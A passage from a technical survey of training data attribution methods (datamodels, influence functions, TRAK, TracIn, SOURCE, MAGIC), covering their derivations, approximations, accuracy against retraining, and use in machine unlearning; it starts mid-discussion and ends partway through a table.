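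Neither rate makes the method practical for pretraining. At six runs per passage, Chang and colleagues' 365 million passages would require about 2.2 billion pretraining runs. If *S* and the noise instead stayed as they were for CIFAR-10 and only log *N* changed, the 300,000 runs would become about 550,000, each a full pretraining run. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but 300,000 fine-tuning runs of one hour each would still occupy a processor for 34 years. Regressions for language models therefore usually assign coefficients to whole data sources rather than single examples.

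The method is now routine for small models. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes estimating the effects of all 60,000 training images in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. This required 5,000 to 8,000 retrained models and took one to ten hours on an ordinary workstation.

### Using the forecast to make a model forget

Once the coefficients have been estimated, forecasting another deletion only requires adding up coefficients. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) uses these forecasts for machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen examples. Many unlearning methods raise the model's loss on those examples. They should stop at the loss that a model retrained without them would have, but that loss is unknown and differs from one example to the next, so these methods raise the loss too much on some examples and too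 little on others.

A datamodel can supply the missing target. In datamodel matching, Georgiev and colleagues take the model's current output on an example and subtract the datamodel's coefficients for the training examples to be forgotten. If the output is a margin of 4.0 and the coefficients sum to 3.2, the target is 0.8. They compute targets for the forgotten examples and a small sample of the rest, then fine-tune the model until its outputs match.

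They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They compared the spread of margins across 100 unlearned models with the spread across 100 retrained ones. Fine-tuning toward the true outputs of retrained models came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the compute. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of the compute to do as well on the forgotten examples. Fine-tuning toward datamodel forecasts instead of the true outputs worked nearly as well and beat all the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison. The match with retraining was weakest for a minority of the examples the model was supposed to keep.

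In these experiments, when the forgotten examples were chosen at random, the forecasts required only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example. For sets of related examples, they also required the effects of the examples on one another. Multiplying all the coefficients by about 0.9 improved the results slightly, so the predicted effects were a little too large.

The 5% figure excludes the compute needed to estimate the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) puts that step at more than 10,000 trained models and judges retraining-based attribution to be out of reach for even moderately resourced academic labs. If each of those models took half as long to train as the full one, the method would save compute overall only after about 5,000 separate requests to forget training data. The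 method has also only been shown to work for single requests and for classifiers with few classes. Matching a language model's outputs directly would require a forecast for every word it might produce next.

### What cheaper methods try to reproduce

Georgiev and colleagues also varied the number of retrained models from 1,000 to 40,000. As the number grew, the forecasts for random subsets kept improving, but unlearning quality began to level off. They then replaced the regression with TRAK, Park and colleagues' gradient-based estimator, which used about a thousandth of the compute. Unlearning quality fell but was still better than with the earlier methods.

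Most newer estimators share the aim of predicting the results of retraining on random subsets, without retraining to make the forecast. Researchers still retrain some models to score the forecasts, usually with the LDS. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses this test on CIFAR-10, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses it on the same dataset after randomly deleting 1% and 5% of the training data.

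In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) keep the sparse regression but simulate the training runs. For each subset, they fit a small correction to the internal activity of an already trained language model so that it predicts the texts in that subset better. They use the resulting change in loss on a target in place of the result of a training run. With 1,000 simulated subsets, they estimated coefficients for about 11.4 million training examples. They checked the predictions against models retrained on 256 subsets. For language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18, the best of the methods they compared. Noise in the retrained models may account for part of the gap between these scores and 1.

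## Forecasting from the finished model: influence functions and TRAK

An influence function needs only one trained model, whereas a datamodel takes thousands of training runs because it is fitted only to their results. If training has found the parameters with the lowest loss, calculus gives the rate at which those parameters change as the weight of one training example changes.

### Deriving the formula

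Write θ̂ for the trained parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over the *n* training examples. Now give z a small extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ(ε), minimise J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

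H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂),

where H is the Hessian of J at θ̂. The chain rule converts this movement of the parameters into a change in the measured quantity φ:

dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/*n* in J, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/*n*. Deletion should therefore change φ by about (1/*n*) ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the example's own gradient, which is large when the model fits the example badly and close to zero when the fit is almost perfect. The first factor, ∇φ, is the sensitivity of the measured quantity to each parameter. The inverse Hessian between them converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where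 the loss is nearly flat.

For the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the loss on the 10 is (10 − θ)². Its gradient at θ̂ = 4 is −12, and the Hessian is 2. The measured quantity is the parameter itself, so ∇φ = 1. The forecast for deleting the 10 is (1/5) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.2, as before.

Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang report the derivative with respect to added weight, so if φ is a test loss, a helpful training example has a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so their score estimates the effect of removing an example, and a helpful example has a positive score.

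### Adding and replacing examples

The derivation also holds when z is not in the training set. In that case J has no term for z, and setting ε = 1/*n* gives the objective for all *n* + 1 examples, up to a constant factor. The forecast for adding z is therefore −(1/*n*) ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), which depends on z only through its gradient. If we add a sixth number, 16, to the five, the formula predicts that the mean will rise by 2.4, to 6.4, but the true mean is 6.

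A network usually fits its own training examples well, so their gradients tend to be small. A new example can have a much larger gradient, so the forecast for adding it may involve a large change in the parameters. A first derivative is least reliable for large changes.

Replacing z with an altered version z′ combines a deletion and an addition, so the estimate uses the difference between their gradients: −(1/*n*) ∇φᵀH⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)). The alteration can be a small change to an image, a different label or a rewritten sentence. Koh and Liang used this formula to attack a classifier that separated photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. They altered training images imperceptibly, choosing the changes predicted to most increase the loss on one test image, and retrained after each step. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Targeting each of those 591 images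 separately, they flipped 335 predictions by altering one of the 1,800 training images, and all but one by altering ten.

Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of that classifier. This amounts to logistic regression, for which the derivation is valid.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that θ̂ is a true minimum, so that ∇J is zero at the starting point. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse and there is only one minimum to follow. The change in weight must be small enough for the gradients and the curvature to stay roughly constant.

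Neural networks usually break the first two conditions. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. A network with more parameters than training examples also has many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that in this case no unique set of parameters minimizes the loss after the data change.

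The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian did not reflect how close an example was to the kink, and the forecasts were far too large. When they recomputed the influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

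### Damping and simpler curvature

The usual repair for flat directions is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The table shows how far a gradient of size 1 moves the parameters in four directions:

| Curvature | Movement without damping | Movement with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
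| −0.02 | −50 | 12.5 |

Damping hardly changes the movement in the steep direction but cuts it by a factor of 100 in the flattest one. In the last row, the loss curves downwards, and without damping the formula gives a parameter change in the wrong direction.

Damping also changes which model is being forecast. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², on movement away from the trained parameters. The forecast is then for a model retrained with this penalty, which actual retraining doesn't include.

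A second repair is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and the other from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. G keeps only the first part, which has no negative eigenvalues for the common losses. The discarded part is small when the model fits its training data almost perfectly, because each of its terms is multiplied by the model's error on a training example.

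### Avoiding the full matrix

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. For each measured quantity φ, they compute one vector, s = H⁻¹∇φ. Each training example's influence is then the dot product of s and that example's gradient. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, so an iterative solver can find s through repeated multiplications.

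Koh and Liang used two solvers. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, goes through the whole training set at every step. The other, LiSSA, adds up terms of the series

H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

and estimates H from a single random example at each step. The series converges only if the loss is scaled so that the curvature isn't too large. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate forecasts, with fewer steps in total than there were training images.

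An iterative solver must restart for each new measured quantity. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead builds an approximate inverse once and reuses it. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) breaks K-FAC down into a series of simplifications. K-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and discards all curvature between layers, leaving one block per layer. It then factors each block into two much smaller matrices.

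The factoring works because a layer's gradient on one example is the product of the layer's inputs, *a*, and the gradients at its outputs, *s*. The exact block is an average of products of the two. K-FAC uses the product of their averages:

average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ).

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each.

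K-FAC's approximation is exact only if inputs and output gradients vary independently. For example, suppose a layer has one weight, and its squared input *a*² and squared output gradient *s*² are both 4 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The curvature is the average of the products, 8, but K-FAC uses the product of the averages, 4, and so doubles the predicted movement.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) reduces this error. It keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. With a single weight, this gives the correct value of 8. In a real layer, those directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't change them. EK-FAC takes little enough compute to use on language models with billions of parameters.

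### Early tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang also tried the formula on a small image network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. Training hadn't converged after 500,000 steps and the Hessian had negative curvature, so they used a damping of 0.01. They deleted 100 training images one at a time, choosing those with the largest predicted effects on the loss for a misclassified test image. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in that loss was 0.86.

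That result was encouraging, but after each deletion, Koh and Liang trained for another 30,000 steps from the finished parameters instead of starting again from random ones. This approach, called a warm start, matches the derivation better than it matches what a developer does when training a new model without some data, which is to start from random parameters (a cold start).

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) also used warm starts in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, but found much less consistent results. Their simplest tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and compared forecasts with retraining for about a sixth of the training flowers. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters,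 and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. On ImageNet, even actual leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. It also noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. The two groups agreed about larger image networks. Forecasts matched retraining well only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

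Epifano and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the test itself. When they retrained the small MNIST network without one image, the loss on the test image fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started in. The measured effect of deletion then included the effect of the extra training. They also showed two sets of forecasts with the same rank correlation, 0.85, even though one followed the true changes closely and the other deviated widely from them.

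### What the damped formula approximates

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch between forecast and retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. The formula follows a minimum from the finished parameters, but real retraining starts from random ones and may end at a different minimum.
2. The proximity gap. Damping holds the new parameters near the old ones.
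3. The non-convergence gap. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
4. Linearization error, which comes from using only the first derivative.
5. Solver error, which comes from computing H⁻¹∇φ approximately.

To measure each part, they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, trained under a series of objectives that moved step by step from ordinary retraining to the influence formula, and compared the networks' outputs at each step. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For the neural networks, which included image classifiers and a two-layer language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. The non-convergence gap was the largest part in the language model, which they trained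 for only ten passes over the data.

So the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. Bae and colleagues state that question as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For the common losses, it is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The second term raises the loss on the example to be deleted, and the third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, θ̂ would exactly minimise this objective even if the original training had stopped early. The influence formula with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact derivative of this altered problem, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also notes.

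On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the forecasts with all three versions of the truth. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Only the cold-start column matters for forecasting a retrained model's behavior, and all five of its values are close to zero. Noise probably explains some of this, because each test covered only a few deletions of single digits. Averaging over hundreds of seeds, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues later did with a different estimator, might have revealed a closer match.

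Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is reasonable when someone only needs a list of examples to inspect. But the PBRF gives little support to claims about how a model would behave if it had never been trained on the data, because it describes a model that was trained on the data and then adjusted slightly to fit it less well.

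They also varied the conditions with a small network trained on MNIST. More weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so no single value of λ minimizes all three. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error.

### TRAK: a linear model built from gradients

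Park and colleagues compute TRAK scores in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The measured quantity is the log-odds of the correct class, and near θ̂ it is roughly its current value plus the dot product of its gradient with the change in parameters. Training then resembles logistic regression in which each example's inputs are its own gradient.
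2. Shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix. Such a projection approximately preserves dot products between gradients, which are all that the regression depends on.
3. Score each training example with a classical formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
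5. Set small scores to zero, much as the penalty in a datamodel does. Park and colleagues use this step only where it improves the forecasts.

If u is the projected gradient for the test example, uᵢ the one for training example *i*, and U the matrix whose rows are all the uᵢ, the score from a single model is

uᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹uᵢ · (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of training example *i*. A positive score means that including the example raises the log-odds of the right answer. The formula has the same three factors as an influence function. UᵀU takes the place of the Hessian, and uᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the training example's gradient with its sign reversed. Park and colleagues note that it also follows from the influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix.

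The projection makes the inverse practical to compute, because UᵀU has only a few thousand rows. Storing the random matrix would take more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million parameters and 1,024 projected dimensions, so the software generates its entries as it needs them. Projecting to more dimensions improved the forecasts up to a point, then made them worse. Park and colleagues suspect that a coarse projection acts as regularisation, much as damping does.

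They scored TRAK on 100 random halves of each training set, with five runs per half. The table gives the LDS, with the number of trained models and the computing time on one GPU in brackets:

| Task | TRAK | Influence function | Datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.271 (20 models, 20 minutes) | 0.037 (1 model, 2 weeks) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 42 hours) |
| QNLI questions, BERT | 0.416 (10 models, 11 hours) | 0.114 (1 model, 12 days) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 4 months) |
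| ImageNet images | 0.188 (100 models, 2 days) | 0.037 (20 models, over 2 months) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 1 year) |

The influence functions in this comparison were at a disadvantage because they used only the gradients of the last layer. With more layers, the LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory. Datamodels outperform TRAK if they have enough training runs.

Training noise only partly explains why TRAK falls short of a perfect score. On both CIFAR-10 and QNLI, TRAK scored less than half the maximum possible with five runs per subset, according to Vary and colleagues' noise estimates. In another CIFAR-10 test with 100 independently trained models, it scored 0.355.

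Averaging over models accounts for much of TRAK's advantage. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, one model gave an LDS of 0.096 and five gave 0.203. The models needn't all come from separate training runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 saved checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, close to the 0.355 from 100 runs. Deng and colleagues instead make several variants of one trained model by switching off random sets of its units, or by briefly fine-tuning small add-on matrices.

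TRAK has also done well on targeted deletions. TRAK with 100 models was about as good as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models at finding small sets of training images whose removal flips a CIFAR-10 prediction. In another test, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short texts about facts, then deleted some of the texts and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the tested facts fell by 34% when they deleted the texts that TRAK ranked highest, by 12% when they deleted the texts labelled as stating those facts, and by 10% when they deleted the texts that a keyword search ranked highest.

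### Whether better curvature gives better forecasts

Bae and colleagues' results leave it unclear whether a more accurate Hessian is worth computing, because if the formula estimates the wrong quantity, computing it more precisely might not help. Hong and colleagues tested this with 1,617 training images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For each setting they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data, so training noise had little effect on the scores.

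More accurate curvature did give better forecasts. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss–Newton matrix had the highest LDS, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For a network with eight hidden layers, the next table divides the total loss in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the four simplifications:

| Simplification | After 10 passes over the data | After 100 | After 1,000 |
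|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Leaving out the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss–Newton matrix was a poor approximation to the Hessian early in training, when the model's errors were still large, but an excellent one near convergence. The eigenvalue correction was worthwhile throughout training. The methods differed less near convergence, so extra precision mattered less for a fully trained model.

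Deeper networks had lower scores with every method, including the exact Hessian, while width made little difference. The depth result supports Basu and colleagues, and is based on far more retraining than either side of the earlier dispute had done.

These networks are tiny, and Hong and colleagues discarded directions with very low curvature instead of using damping, so the ranking might change under the usual practice of damping. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from the eigenvalue correction in much larger, GPT-2-type models. But they tested whether the top-ranked sentences had the relevant property, and they compressed the gradients first, so the two results don't directly conflict.

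Even an exact Hessian describes the loss only near the final parameters. It doesn't capture the order of the examples, the step sizes or when training stopped, all of which affect the parameters that retraining produces. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC differentiates through the training steps themselves, and its predictions have matched the results of retraining much more closely than TRAK's or EK-FAC's have.

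## Forecasting by differentiating through the training run

Unrolling computes a training example's influence by following its effect through the known sequence of steps that produced the final parameters. This is possible because each step is a formula that can be differentiated. Influence functions assume that training reached a single minimum, which neural networks rarely reach, but unrolling works wherever training stopped.

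Take plain gradient descent with step sizes ηₜ and batches of B examples. If the weight of an example z rises slightly, the parameters shift by −(ηₜ/B)∇L(z, θₜ) per unit of extra weight at each step t that uses z. Every later step multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The total effect on the final parameters is

dθ̂/dε = −Σₜ (ηₜ/B) · Pₜ · ∇L(z, θₜ),

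where the sum covers the steps that use z, and Pₜ is the product of the factors I − ηH for all steps after t. The formula contains no inverse Hessian.

The difference shows up when gradient descent fits the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1 and stopping after two steps. The parameter moves from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1.44, far short of the mean, 4. In the first step, the 10 has an effect of 0.4. The second step multiplies this by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, giving 0.32, and adds 0.368, so the total estimated effect is 0.688. Leaving the 10 out of both steps actually lowers the result by 0.704. The influence function, computed at 1.44, predicts a fall of 1.712 because it assumes that training has finished.

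Unrolling can also follow an example's effect through a later stage of training on other data. The obstacle is the amount of computing it requires. Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024).

### TracIn: adding up gradient products

The simplest method ignores what later steps do to an example's effect. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines an example's influence as the total fall in test loss over the steps that use it. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss over training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls that condition unrealistic because training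 on one example at a time would be far too slow.

For batches, TracIn approximates each example's share of the fall by the step size times the dot product of two gradients, divided by the batch size. The practical version evaluates the gradients only at saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ),

where z′ is the test example and θᵢ the parameters at checkpoint *i*. For single steps, the gradient approximation is good. On a small digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

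Leaving out these factors causes a large error over many steps. In the two-step example, TracIn's sum for the parameter is 0.4 + 0.368 = 0.768, close to the true 0.704. After 100 steps the sum would be 24.8, but removing the 10 would lower the result by only 1.5.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that deletion is the wrong standard when the data contain near-copies, because removing one copy may change nothing even though the copies are influential together. That is a fair reason to use TracIn to find relevant data, but for someone who plans to delete just one copy, the correct forecast in that case is no change.

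TracIn was tested mainly on finding wrong labels, not on forecasting the results of retraining. In the test, 10% of CIFAR-10's training images were mislabelled, and each method ranked all the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions, with both methods restricted to the last layer.

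### SOURCE: a few segments in place of thousands of steps

SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, approximates the effect of later training steps. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian (H) as constant within each one. A segment of K steps with step size η then multiplies any earlier shift in the parameters by approximately exp(−ηKH). This factor is close to zero in directions of high curvature, so later training erases the shift there, but it is close to 1 in flat directions, where the shift persists.

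Within a segment, the effect of an example along a direction with curvature σ is its average gradient in that direction times

(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

With 100 steps of size 0.1, this multiplier is 0.1 for a curvature of 10, 6.3 for a curvature of 0.1, and just under 10 for a curvature of 0.001. An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives 0.099, 5 and 9.9 for the same curvatures. A damped influence function therefore roughly matches SOURCE with a single segment, and the appropriate damping depends on how long training lasted.

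In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used three segments and six checkpoints, and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function. The formula averages over the order of the batches, so it is closer to a forecast of the average result across runs than of the result of one particular run.

The tests of SOURCE covered models ranging from a digit classifier with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with 120 million. When each method used a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and a similarity measure. When every method averaged over ten models, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

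SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. In one test, networks were trained for only three passes over data with corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another, image classifiers were trained on one dataset and then on a second, and the task was to forecast the effect of deleting examples from the first. SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten. Every method's score fell sharply when only one example was deleted.

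### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC drops the approximations and differentiates every step as the computer performed it. Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that scale each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. The state sₜ therefore includes those averages as well as the parameters. Each step computes sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ(sₜ, **w**)), where gₜ is the weighted sum of the gradients in the batch. The chain rule then gives

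∇f(**w**) = Σₜ (∂f/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ(sₜ, gₜ(sₜ, **w**))/∂**w**).

The first factor is the sensitivity of the measured quantity to the state after step t. The second is the direct effect of the data weights on that step. The computation runs backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to the final state.
2. Load the state and the batch from the step before.
3. Compute how the weights of that batch affected the measured quantity through this step, and add the result to a running total.
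4. Convert the sensitivity to the later state into a sensitivity to the earlier one, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

The result is the metagradient, a list with one derivative for each training example. To forecast the measurement after some examples are deleted, one subtracts their derivatives from the original measurement. A single backward pass is therefore enough to forecast the measurement for any subset of the training data.

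Differentiating backwards through training requires the states in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. With Adam, a model with a billion parameters has a state of about 12 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY. If training is deterministic, rerunning the steps from an earlier state recreates any later one. REPLAY cuts the run into *k* segments and saves only the first state of each. It then reruns the last segment, cuts it into *k* smaller segments, and continues until it has a few consecutive states in memory. After differentiating through those, it deletes them and moves to the preceding ones.

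For *T* steps, storage grows in proportion to *k* log*ₖ* *T*, and the total number of training runs is 1 + log*ₖ* *T*. With 4,096 steps and *k* = 16, the method stores about 48 states instead of 4,096 but requires running training four times, in addition to the backward computation.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. The measured quantity was always the loss on one test example. They compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. For deletions of 1%, the average rank correlations were:

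| Model | Training data | Test examples | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, instruction-tuned | about 300,000 prompts and responses | 32 | 0.97 | no better than chance |

The instruction tuning froze Gemma's original parameters and trained only small add-on matrices. The test examples were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. MAGIC also came close to a perfect score for GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text. Its forecasts had the right size as well as the right order, so they needed no rescaling.

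Part of the gap in the table comes from the choice of test. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average effects across seeds, so they can't capture effects specific to one seed, which lowers their scores on a fixed-seed test. A score of 0.25 here may understate how well they forecast the average of many runs.

MAGIC's own accuracy declined as the deletions grew, and was visibly lower at 20%. Only the change in the data can explain this, because the derivative is exact and the seed is fixed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* gives figures for two settings, each with 500 test examples and 300 retrained models:

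| Model | 1% deleted | 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The fine-tuned model's loss was almost linear in the data weights over this range, but the classifier's loss was not, even for deletions of 5% of the images. This is probably because fine-tuning makes small adjustments to parameters that are already good, though the two experiments also differed in data, optimizer and architecture.

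Engstrom and colleagues move further from the original dataset by repeatedly taking a small step towards better data, retraining, and recomputing the metagradient. Choosing Gemma-2B's instruction-tuning examples this way raised its MMLU accuracy from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5%. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each demonstration affects a policy trained by imitation.

### One replay for each measured quantity

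In practice, computing a metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each measured quantity needs a separate metagradient. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time barely rises with more test images, while MAGIC's rises in proportion, so MAGIC would take about 250 hours for a thousand images.

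The measured quantity can be an average, however, so forecasting the mean loss on a thousand prompts takes only one replay. Compute becomes a problem when someone wants a separate forecast for each prompt, because each forecast needs its own replay.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces it by exploiting the fact that differentiation is linear. One replay can return any weighted combination of the metagradients of many test examples. Its method, SPELL, chooses informative combinations and reconstructs the individual metagradients from them, with one additional forward pass through training for each replay. The saving comes with a large loss of accuracy. For 500 test examples and 1% deletions, the scores were:

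| Replays | CIFAR-10 classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using the same 50 replays on 50 of the test examples, and estimating the rest from those, scored 0.22 and 0.27. A companion method, MAGE, matched the full table of influences more closely than SPELL but predicted retraining less well. That match depends mostly on the test examples with the largest influences, whereas the LDS weights every test example equally.

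### Making training smooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful with ordinary training recipes. The derivative at the original dataset is of little use if it changes wildly when the data change slightly. To measure how stable it is, they train three models: one on the original data, one after a small change to the data, and one after twice that change. They then check whether each parameter moved in the same direction in both halves of the change, giving more weight to the parameters that moved most. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1.

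Widening ResNet-9, scaling down its final output, or moving its normalisation layers to before the nonlinear functions raised its smoothness score. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also modify the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by a square root. The derivative of a square root is very large near zero, so they add a small constant under the root. Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the rest, but the forecast then leaves out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

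A forecast describes training with the smoothed recipe, so it applies to an existing model only if the model's developers used that recipe and can reproduce the run exactly.

### Sources of error in cheaper unrolling

Most unrolling methods remain approximate, and many use the formula for plain gradient descent even when the model trained with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the damage. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the remaining steps unchanged, and compared the change in loss with the forecast. They then derived a new formula, AdamW-influence, which follows the effect through the optimizer's running averages too. The rank correlations across training examples were:

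| Model and data | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
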